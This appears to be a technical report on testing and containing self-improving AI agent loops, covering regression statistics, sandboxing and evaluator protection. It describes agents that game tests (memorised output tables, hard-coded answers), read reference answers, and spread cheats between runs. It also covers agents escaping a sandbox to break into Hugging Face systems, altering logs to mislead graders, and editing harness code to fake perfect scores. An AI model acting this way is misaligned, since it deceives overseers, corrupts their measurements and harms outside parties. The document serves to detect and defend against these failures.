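| True pass rate after the change (from 90%) | Cases per version for an 80% chance of detection | Chance that 50 cases reveal the drop |
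|---|---|---|
| 89% | 11,600 | 7% |
| 88% | 3,000 | 9% |
| 85% | 540 | 19% |
| 80% | 155 | 41% |
| 70% | 46 | 83% |

With 50 cases, a regression suite raises an alarm 9% of the time when there is a real two-point drop, hardly more often than when there is none. Running both versions on the same cases makes the drop easier to detect. If their results differ on 10% of cases, about 1,500 cases are enough to detect it.

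Anthropic's guide and course material both suggest starting with 20 to 50 real tasks. That is sensible for an agent early in development, when changes tend to have large effects, but the guide adds that mature agents may need bigger suites. An improvement loop that has run for a while mostly produces small effects. It also tests many candidates, so even a gate that stops most harmful changes will let some through.

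Anthropic reported that its evaluations missed a regression in Claude Code. In April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing in which its chosen evaluations showed no regressions, the company added an instruction to the prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. When users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. It now runs a broad suite on each model for every change to the prompt.

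Passing every test for a rare and serious failure is also weak evidence that an agent avoids it. If an agent passes 50 privacy tests out of 50, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 passes in a row. Planting known faults gives a team a more direct idea of what its suite would miss.

Random failures cause the opposite problem. An agent that passes each of 50 cases 99% of the time will fail at least one of them in 39% of runs, so a gate that requires a perfect result will reject many harmless changes. Repeating a single case can show whether its pass rate has dropped, but this takes many runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a tool that runs agents several times and compares versions with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. If the old version passed a case ten times out of ten, the new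 one would have to fail it at least four times out of ten for the drop to be significant at the 5% level.

### Losses that an average hides

*CASPER* (2026) favours checking for regressions by slice, a group of related cases on which the system should do uniformly well or uniformly badly. Results on single cases are too erratic to show a regression reliably, and an overall average can hide one. For example, suppose a suite has 900 ordinary requests and 100 refunds, and the agent passes 90% of each. A change raises the pass rate on ordinary requests to 93% and lowers it on refunds to 75%. The agent now passes 27 more ordinary requests and 15 fewer refunds, so its overall pass rate rises by 1.2 points even though its failure rate on refunds has more than doubled.

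Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes a loss of this sort at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Engineers building an agent to investigate the causes of outages added a feature that took the name of the affected service from the alert and gave it to the agent at the start. The feature helped with the type of investigation they had been testing, but it also brought in a lot of irrelevant data that confused the agent in unrelated ones. Nothing crashed and no test failed, so the engineers noticed only when the agent began to miss causes across many internal investigations. Barton doesn't give the size of the loss, and without a representative test set the team had no reliable way to measure it at the time.

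Datadog built a large collection of past incidents, each with its known cause and a reconstruction of the data available at the time. Engineers can filter the incidents by technology, problem type, alert type and difficulty. They test most changes on the relevant incidents and run the whole collection once a week. A weekly run later revealed a problem with a new tool-selection method that had looked excellent on a small subset.

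The early reconstructions were also unrealistically easy because they contained little data beyond what explained the outage. Adding unrelated services and background errors lowered the agent's pass rate by about 11%, and Barton reports that the results then predicted its performance in real use much better. When a regression suite's cases are too easy, its pass rate can stay at 100% while the system gets worse.

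Checking slices separately increases the chance of a false alarm. If a suite has 20 independent slices and each raises a false alarm 5% of the time, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Each slice also has fewer cases than the whole suite, which makes its score noisier. When a slice raises an alarm, the loop can run more cases from that slice before rejecting the candidate.

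### Small losses that add up

As with Ganesan's rule, tolerated losses can add up when a gate compares each candidate only with the version it would replace. If the tolerance is one point, twenty changes that each lose one point will all pass, taking the system from 90% to 70%. If the gate also compares every candidate with a fixed baseline of 90%, the second change fails because it would bring the system to 88%.

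Developers should measure the baseline over more repeated runs than an ordinary candidate, because a lucky or unlucky result would distort every later comparison. The baseline also goes out of date as the system improves. If it is 80% and the system has since reached 90%, a gate that allows a one-point drop from the baseline would still let the system fall to 79%. Developers should therefore raise the baseline after a gain that fresh cases confirm, but not to the loop's highest recorded score, which is probably partly due to luck.

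The tolerances have to be fixed before the search begins, since it is easy to find a reason for a slightly larger one once an attractive candidate has narrowly failed. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SoL-Pi*, used preset tolerances in a loop that made a coding agent called Pi use fewer tokens. That search carries an obvious danger, because an agent that gives up early also uses fewer tokens. The team chose the measures of capability, the acceptable loss on each and the measures of efficiency in advance, and the optimiser could change none of them. Candidates then faced two gates:

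1. Every measure of capability had to stay within its tolerance.
2. At least one measure of efficiency had to improve.

The capability gate is a hard one, so no saving in tokens can make up for failing it.

The loop tested 152 ideas on 535 tasks and kept four changes. Liu and colleagues then tested the combined result on EdgeBench, 51 tasks kept out of the search. It used 49% fewer tokens than the original Pi and cost a third less, but its average score was 42.0, compared with 44.8 for the original. With a different language model, Claude Opus 5, the new version scored 42.2 and the original 44.8. On a second benchmark, the new version solved 15 of 63 tasks and the original solved 18.

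Liu and colleagues call the EdgeBench performance comparable. The gap of three tasks on the second benchmark could easily be chance, though all three comparisons point the same way. Losing 6% of the score to save a third of the cost may well be worthwhile, but staying within tolerance on the development tasks didn't prevent scores from falling on other tasks. The results also show why a gate should test accepted changes together. With Opus 5, the four changes each scored between 43.4 and 50.5 on their own, but the combination scored lower than any of them.

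### Features that pass alone and fail together

Datadog's engineers at first tested each of their agent's tools separately, but found that failures often arose when the agent incorrectly combined correct results from several tools. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in programs written by coding agents. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. Hidden tests combine the same features and add no requirements beyond the specification.

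In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test asks for all three in one query. The measure is

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their hidden pass rates varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21), so length alone is a poor predictor of the gap for any particular program.

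This is probably because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, not counting groups of three or more. No regression suite can cover every combination, but a suite that only tests features one at a time will miss a change that breaks only the way they work together. The combinations users need most often should therefore have their own tests.

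Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", and some of the gap plainly comes from gaming. In one run, an agent that had to write a C compiler produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because its visible score was lower.

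Most of the gap looks more like inability or a lack of useful feedback than deliberate exploitation, which was rare in the programs the team inspected. Agents much more often wrote each feature separately, with no shared way of keeping track of the data. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in building a coherent program.

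Showing agents some tests of combinations gave mixed results. In the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent had the ability but lacked the signal, though the task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth nine points. In the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it barely moved. Whether an agent lacks the ability or the signal matters for the choice of remedy, because hiding tests discourages memorising but doesn't help an agent that can't design a large program. It matters very little for the decision to accept a candidate, since the database is broken in either case. The gap also has to be read alongside the pass rates, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

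A human-supervised project had a smaller gap with a different cause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passed every test in its target suite, a well-known collection of over 900 programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled combinations well but accepted invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The target suite contained only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. Anthropic found the same one-sidedness in its web-search tests.

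### Wrong solutions that pass official tests

Established test suites have similar gaps. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, re-examined 4,487 solutions by leading models that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks, and concluded that 1,545 (34.4%) broke a requirement of the task. The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks people had screened by hand, to 43.5% on DeepSWE and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon (15 of 28 solutions). The last two benchmarks use purpose-written tests meant to avoid this weakness.

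In this method, one agent compares a solution with the written task and writes a test for each suspected fault. A test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the suspect solution fails it. A second agent then checks that the task requires the behaviour being tested. This gives much firmer evidence than a model's opinion, because anybody can rerun the test.

In one case, a straightforward regression, the task was to make the music server Navidrome store the locations of album artwork, which required a new database column. The solution changed the program to use the column but never created it. The official evaluation ran a single test, which checked only that the program could find an image file, and listed no tests that had to keep passing. The project already had database tests that fail on this solution with a "no such column" error. A loop that works on existing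 software should therefore run the project's whole test suite before it accepts a change, even if it uses only a small selection of tests while searching.

The 34.4% is an estimate, since models made the judgements and some tasks are ambiguous. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that audits a few solutions to each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72% of the faulty solutions at about 15% of the cost. However, the full audit confirmed only about half of the cheaper version's rejections, partly because the reference solution sometimes fixes a detail that the task leaves open. Somebody should check that a test from one failed candidate reflects a real requirement before all later candidates have to pass it.

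Yao and colleagues make no claim about the models' intentions. In one task, a program had to count the database notes it couldn't move because of a conflict. One solution always reported one conflict and passed because the official test contained exactly one. The task description mentioned recording "one failure", so this might have been a shortcut or an honest misreading.

### Fixes for failures that never happened

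A harness can also get worse by accumulating parts it doesn't need. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, asked language models to improve a harness for a simple board game after reading records of past games. Every move in the records was marked as legal, and one of the available guards blocked a type of illegal move that never occurred in them. The models added this guard in none of 60 runs when the records had no noticeable pattern, but in 15 of 60 when some games happened to return to the same square. They often explained that repeated moves probably broke a special rule, but the game had no such rule. One of the five models accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. Telling the models that the list of rules was complete stopped them from adding the guard, as did removing the suggestion that the records showed failures.

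Wang and colleagues then let models add guards over four rounds, using the number of failures to decide which guards to keep. When the rule was to accept any change that didn't increase failures, the useless guard had entered 11 of 60 runs by the fourth round. A stricter rule, which required fewer failures, rejected the guard when a model proposed it alone, but it still entered 2 of 60 runs bundled with a real fix. Neither rule gives any reason to remove the guard later, because the number of failures is the same with or without it.

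The rule that worked accepted a guard only if the model cited a recorded failure that the guard prevented, and a program confirmed the failure was real. It kept the useless guard out of all 60 runs and let the genuine fixes into all 60. Most real systems have no program that can recognise every failure with certainty, but a loop can require a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Liu and colleagues used only software fixes that met this standard for their practice tasks.

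The experiment is artificial because its loop could add guards but not remove them, and because the useless guard had no effect on the game. In a working system every extra check takes time, and a guard that enforces an imaginary rule may block something legitimate. The regression suite can expose these problems if it measures speed against a fixed baseline and includes harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. A loop can also try deleting each guard in turn and keep the deletion if the suite still passes. This is only as safe as the suite is thorough, because a suite with no example of a rare but real failure will still pass after the loop deletes the guard against it.

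## Sandboxes and what they must keep apart

Held-out tests and regression suites are useful only if candidates have to do the work to pass them, and an agent that can open the answer file will pass both without doing it. A sandbox prevents this by isolating the candidate from the outside world, the answers, and the contents of other runs. A leak to the outside world can damage other people's systems. Leaks of answers or of other runs' contents are harder to notice, because the loop keeps running normally even though its scores no longer measure how well candidates do the work.

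The optimiser needs isolation as much as the candidate does. In a loop like autoresearch, the agent that edits the code also runs it, with the same access to files and the network.

### The candidate and the outside world

The safest network rule is to block every connection except the few that the work requires. Blocking only known dangers leaves the sandbox open to any that the developer didn't think of. A complete block is practical for a training script, which needs only its data, but harder for an agent, which usually has to call a language model and install software. A developer can install the software before the run starts. A small program outside the sandbox can hold the access key and forward only the model calls. It can also count tokens and stop a run that uses too many.

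Under the security principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task needs. In the Gray Swan scenario, the agent could not have deleted another team's file if it had permission to delete only its own run's files. Least privilege also rules out keeping live credentials, which are passwords or keys that work on real systems, in a sandbox. They can get in by accident, for example in a settings file copied from a laptop, and any code that can read the file can use them.

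Limits on time, memory, disk space and the number of running processes stop one faulty candidate from halting the whole loop. They also protect the scores, because a candidate that overloads a shared machine makes the others running on it look slow. In early July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI took down a shared internal service for installing software by overloading it. OpenAI also found that the longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their sandbox, so a cap on working time is a safety measure as well as a way to save money.

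Finally, a program outside the sandbox should record what happens inside it and keep the log where the candidate can't reach it. Otherwise a crash or an agent can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. OpenAI's investigation found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their actions to mislead an automated grader.

### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox's strength depends largely on what the code inside shares with the host, the machine it runs on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices and handles programs' requests to use them.

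| Method | What the code shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole kernel | Very little; it starts almost at once |
| Container with a substitute kernel | A small part of the kernel, because a separate program handles most requests | Slower file and network operations; some software won't run |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, and the software that divides it between machines | More memory and a slower start, though stripped-down "micro" versions start in under a second |

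A container is an ordinary program with a restricted view of the machine. It has its own files and list of processes, but it uses the same kernel as everything else on the host, so a serious flaw in that kernel can expose the host and every other container on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Code that takes control of that kernel still has to get through the layer underneath, which is usually much smaller and offers fewer places to attack.

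A container is reasonable for a loop that only adjusts numerical settings in code a person wrote, but it is a weak choice for code written by an agent that might try to escape. OpenAI ran its research agents in containers until July 2026. On 20 July it made micro virtual machines compulsory for all work in the affected research environment, and it now requires virtual machines for any high-risk or untrusted code that a model writes.

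None of the three methods controls what the code can reach over the network. Two agents in separate virtual machines are not isolated from each other if both can write to the same internal service.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI made these changes after the most serious failure of a test sandbox yet made public. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents gained access to the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that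 about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been in contact, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered their involvement on 20 July, announced it the next day, and published its technical report on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the break-in the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models.

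OpenAI had tested this sandbox and believed it was sound. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach shared services that had wider access. The sandbox mainly lacked a second barrier that didn't depend on the first. OpenAI now isolates the network at two separate levels, around each sandbox and around the whole group of machines. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a controlled service for specific tasks that need it. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network rules. OpenAI also removed the package service from that research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services.

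The two levels help only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose each has a one in 100 chance of failing during a run. If the failures are unrelated, both levels fail in one run in 10,000. If both trust the same service and that service is the likely cause of failure, both still fail in close to one run in 100. Replacing containers with virtual machines would therefore not have been enough.

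OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by reward).

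Better monitoring would have helped little without a rule for stopping the run. A team at OpenAI noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the shared service went down on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in began.

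Under the new rules, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and a system that ends a run if nobody answers the page. For an improvement loop that runs overnight, it makes sense to pause automatically on a serious alert and let a person decide whether to restart, since a false alarm would waste only a few hours of computing.

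The remaining additions test whether the barriers still work. OpenAI is adding tripwires (decoys that an agent has no legitimate reason to touch) and automated programs that regularly try to get past the controls. It notes that gaps often open by accident, when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. A sandbox therefore needs its own regression tests, run repeatedly.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, presents sandboxing as one safeguard alongside alignment, blocking and monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the incident showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. It also reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

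Most improvement loops don't need all of this. The incident involved an unusually persistent research model, a test whose tasks are break-ins, and no production safeguards. A loop that edits the prompt of a model with no tools carries far less risk. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A single developer can set up the basic measures (no network, no live credentials, a log outside the sandbox and an automatic stop).

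### The candidate and the answers

Wahi gives the clearest measurement of how scores change when agents can read the reference answers. In early runs, the agents had file-reading tools, and their workspaces still contained results from previous evaluations, including the reference answers. These runs scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, while clean runs of the same agent scored 68.1% (32 cases). One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it would output the exact text that the reference answer specified.

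The same thing happened on five other suites. Scores were 100% on every suite when the answers were in reach, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. A score that is always 100% is useless to an improvement loop because it doesn't separate good candidates from bad ones. It stays at 100% even when a change ruins the agent's legal reasoning.

Cheating may not explain all of the 31.9-point difference on the contract suite. The clean runs lacked file tools as well as old result files, and an honest agent might have used those tools to do better. Wahi's claim that the 100% scores were false is better supported, because the contract suite contained a faulty case that no honest agent could pass (an accidental canary case).

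The most reliable protection is to keep the answers out of the candidate's environment. The candidate receives the inputs and writes its outputs, and a separate program outside that environment compares the outputs with the answers. This is safer than leaving the answers inside and forbidding access, because a permissions mistake inside the environment can't expose them. The scoring code should also stay outside, where the candidate can't edit it.

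Answers can also appear outside the answer files, in old logs or, as in the first Quran study, in error messages. OpenAI says that most of the cheating it sees in training involves finding answers on public websites or in version history, the record of a project's earlier states. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found the original and copied it, and the high reward reinforced this behaviour. An improvement loop that keeps high-scoring candidates would also have reinforced it.

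Blocking network access protects the outside world, and when tests come from public benchmarks, it also stops the model from looking up the answers. It can't remove answers the model memorised during training, so to avoid those the developer needs new or private test cases.

The optimiser can also weaken this boundary without accessing the answers itself. Three of the 13 edits that Wahi's gates stopped or reversed contained instructions for the agent under test to read files or run commands. In a workspace full of old results, such an edit might have produced an excellent score. Wahi's harness fixes the access rights of the optimiser and the other advisory agents when it creates them, so no prompt can give them file access later.

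### One run and the next

Runs need to be separate so that agreement between them counts as evidence. Three runs that arrive at the same method independently are good evidence for it, but if the second and third read the first one's work, the three amount to only one result.

Askarbekuly and colleagues found two leaks of this kind in the Quran experiments. The leak through shared files came from Git, the standard system for recording versions of code. The team had given a Codex run its own working folder, but the folder shared its version history with other runs. The agent read the logs of the earlier study and a Claude run's unfinished program. Deleting those files from the folder would not have helped, because they would have remained in the history.

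The other leak involved Claude Code's memory feature, which keeps notes between sessions. Two Claude runs saved unrequested advice addressed to "future runs on this repo". The notes had no effect, but only because the team never reused a folder location. The instructions didn't forbid this, and the feature is designed to let an agent leave notes for later sessions, even though doing so can spoil an experiment.

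The team discarded the affected results and repeated the runs. Each new run used a fresh folder containing a copy of the project with only one history entry and no test data. The team recommends checking the agent's memory, global settings and account after every run, because these lie outside the project folder. A developer who rebuilds the sandbox each time can easily overlook a memory that the agent's vendor keeps on a server.

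Leaks between runs can spread cheating as well as good ideas. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy the tests, and allowed them to stop and report the problem. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% among agents that saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat rather than none raised the rate from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% for another and from 17% to 58% for a third. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

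The effect was weaker without official approval, but it didn't vanish. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In networks of 256 agents, where no work carried a label, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

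Vaid's results also support starting each experiment with a fresh agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the influence came from the conversation itself.

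Less controlled evidence shows how fast this can happen. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a simulation at Google DeepMind in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and shared a library of what they had learned. They correctly solved 37 in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. A progress chart would have shown them solving problems at nearly twice their earlier rate. Those 27 minutes are less than the half hour OpenAI gives its staff to assess an alert.

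It is less clear how much agents influenced one another in the Hugging Face incident. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the shared channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat. However, the tasks were artificial, with a test that no honest program could pass, and most of the agents ran on the same model.

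The agents that Ning and colleagues studied found far fewer improvements without a log of past trials, so cutting off all memory between trials would be a poor response. A developer can keep a deliberate log while closing the accidental channels. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. It also seems sensible to log a known cheat only as a failed attempt, without its code, although Vaid didn't test whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

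### What isolation costs

Some candidates fail only because the sandbox changes the test conditions. When Wahi removed the file tools, four cases timed out because the agent kept trying to read a reference file, as the start of its prompt instructed. Adding a note further down that told the agent not to use missing tools fixed two of the cases, and placing a more forceful version above the original instruction fixed all four. A loop that started from the original version could have spent its first rounds adapting the prompt to the sandbox and recorded gains that would not carry over to a product where the file was available.

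Isolation can also make a task impossible, which can lead an agent to try to escape the sandbox. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's training tasks asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but the environment unintentionally blocked the internet. The agent tried to get past the block. ExploitGym had a similar problem for a different reason, because some of its tasks may have no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised channel. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

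Before a loop starts, the developer should therefore run a known solution to each task inside the sandbox. If the solution fails, something the task needs is missing, and the developer can supply a local copy or a recorded response from the real service. Agents also need an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. A scoring function that gives zero to both an honest report and a failed attempt gives the agent no reason to stop trying. The option to report isn't enough, since all of Vaid's agents had it and many cheated anyway.

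A model's behaviour also depends on its harness. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's products instead of the plain research set-up. Results from one setting can therefore be a very poor guide to behaviour in the other. Loops that rewrite prompts and harnesses are a particular concern because they could delete the instructions that keep an agent within bounds. If the sandbox blocks every harmful action, this loss won't affect the score. It might still be visible in the log, provided that the regression suite counts attempts as well as successes.

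A model may also recognise the sandbox as a test from clues such as an empty network, invented company names or a folder called "eval". In peralice's tentative experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated far less when one added line mentioned a benchmark. A sandbox with obvious clues could have the same effect, and a developer would then select candidates for how they behave when a task looks like a test. Realistic files and a copy of the production harness reduce the clues without opening the network.

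A developer can repeat that experiment by running the same tasks with and without a line that announces a test. If the model's behaviour changes, the scores depend on whether it treats the task as a test. If its behaviour doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because being tested may not affect its behaviour, or it may have detected the sandbox both times.

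## Who may change the evaluator

A sandbox can keep a running candidate away from the code that scores it, but it doesn't help if the loop has permission to edit that code. Many loops now improve an agent's harness, which often includes the code that runs the agent on test tasks, computes its score, saves the result and chooses the version to build on. Some changes to this code may be justified, such as fixing a crash in the test runner, but permission to make them also lets the optimiser make the next version look better than it is.

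### Altered measurements

A candidate can cheat without altering the measurement. The Codex programs that memorised verse numbers gave the right answers on those recordings, and the scoring code reported this correctly. When something alters the measurement, the score no longer describes what the candidate did. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a mostly harmless change containing two lines that replace the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

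Scoring the same candidate again with an untouched copy of the evaluator usually shows whether a high score came from memorised answers or tampering. The score stays high if the candidate memorised the answers but falls to its true value if the accuracy was overwritten. The first problem calls for better test cases and the second for limits on who can edit what.

The untouched copy has to include everything that produces the evaluator's evidence, as a case in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper's system, the DGM, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its versions. One experiment was meant to stop the underlying model from inventing tool use. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result as plain text without running anything. The agent's code put special markers in the log at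 each real tool call. A checking function, hidden from the agent, searched the model's own text for those markers. Finding one there would show that the model was imitating a tool call.

One version of the agent deleted the markers from the logging code, although it had been told not to. The checker then found no imitations and gave it a perfect score of 2.0. The best version that tried to solve the problem scored 1.67. The checking function was unchanged, so rerunning it on the same log would have given 2.0 again. A comment in the edited code described the change as a move to a structured log format, so the deletion may have been a careless attempt to tidy up. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the agent could see the checking functions, but hiding them did not prevent it.

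### Five functions and seven obligations

Wang and colleagues sort cases of harness tampering by the function of the harness that fails and the obligation that the change violates. The seven obligations are:

- **Measurement validity:** a measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it.
- **Representational fidelity:** a record matches the event or value it stands for.
- **Procedural integrity:** a step follows the procedure that governs it.
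- **Authorisation and access boundaries:** actions stay within the permitted limits.
- **Protected artifact and state integrity:** protected files and data keep their required contents.
- **Provenance and source attribution:** each item carries the right source, run and version.
- **Required-set completeness:** nothing that should be counted or passed on is missing.

The table gives one example for each function. The recording example comes from the study, and the others are illustrations.

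| Function | What it does | Example of tampering | Obligation violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Loads and runs a candidate | Gives the candidate three attempts at each task when the rules allow one | Procedural integrity |
| Evaluation | Turns outputs into scores | Leaves crashed tasks out of the pass rate | Required-set completeness |
| Selection | Decides which candidate to keep | Compares the candidate with a lower score from a different run | Provenance |
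| Recording | Saves versions, results and decisions | Overwrites the computed accuracy with 1.0 | Representational fidelity |
| Propagation | Passes code, notes and records to later rounds | Copies hidden test answers into the next version's notes | Access boundaries |

Protecting only the scoring formula would prevent very few of these problems, because in four of the five examples the result would mislead the loop even if the formula were correct.

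Both labels depend only on how the code changed, not on what the model intended or whether the change helped the candidate. A programming mistake that loses some test results therefore counts as tampering, as does an edit that lowers the score.

### Testing auditors on planted edits

Real harness changes don't come with reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues planted edits with known labels. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had GPT-5.6 Sol add one to five pairs of edits to each. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one violated an obligation. The pairing stopped an auditor from scoring well just by recognising the style of machine-written additions.

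In the easier test, the auditor received the whole change and judged a few specified lines. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate, at 90.4%. In the harder test, the auditor had to find the bad lines itself, as it would have to in a real loop.

| Auditor | Bad edits found | Good edits wrongly flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
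| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The share of bad edits found is a poor measure on its own. The trained Qwen model found nearly as many bad edits as the best auditors, but only because it flagged almost everything.

Wang and colleagues chose Luna, which costs far less than Sol, to audit the public records of five systems. ADAS searches for new agent designs, AFlow searches for workflows that combine several model calls, and HyperAgents extends the DGM by letting the agent rewrite the part of itself that proposes changes. ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits the files for its tasks but not its own harness.

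| System | Iterations with at least one flagged edit | Flagged edits per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

### How many alarms are right

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how common bad edits are. Suppose a loop makes 1,000 edits and 1% of them are bad. Luna would flag about 7.5 of the 10 bad edits and about 62 of the 990 good ones, so only about 11% of its alarms would be right. If 5% of the edits were bad, it would flag 37 of the 50 bad edits and 60 of the 950 good ones, and about 38% of its alarms would be right.

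| Share of edits that are bad | Luna's alarms that are right | Gemini 3.7 Flash's alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 56% |
| 5% | 38% | 87% |
| 20% | 75% | 97% |
| 50% | 92% | 99% |

When tampering is rare, an auditor that seldom raises an alarm gives a person much less to check, although Gemini misses three quarters of the bad edits. Its 0.2% error rate is based on only a few mistakes, so the figures in the last column are rough.

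This calculation shows that a flagged edit needs checking before anyone calls it tampering. Its figure of 89% false findings applies to the five systems only if about 1% of their edits were bad, and nobody knows the real share. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the main paper doesn't give the share they confirmed, which would be the most useful figure here.

The reported shares are also hard to interpret because they count iterations, while the error rates count edits. If every iteration contained a single edit and every edit were bad, we would expect Luna to flag about 75% of iterations. It flagged 84.6% of ADAS iterations. Either the iterations contained several suspicious edits each, or Luna flags real code at a different rate than the planted examples.

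The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of edits in an iteration. Three harmless edits that look suspicious have an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm, which is about equal to AFlow's share. False alarms alone could explain HyperAgents' 73.6% only if a typical iteration contained about 20 such edits, but that would produce around 1.3 flagged edits per iteration instead of the reported 0.94. The 6.3% rate also comes from edits designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits probably trigger fewer false alarms. Many of the findings in ADAS, HyperAgents and the DGM are therefore likely to be real violations under the study's definition, while AFlow's figure is weak evidence that it had any.

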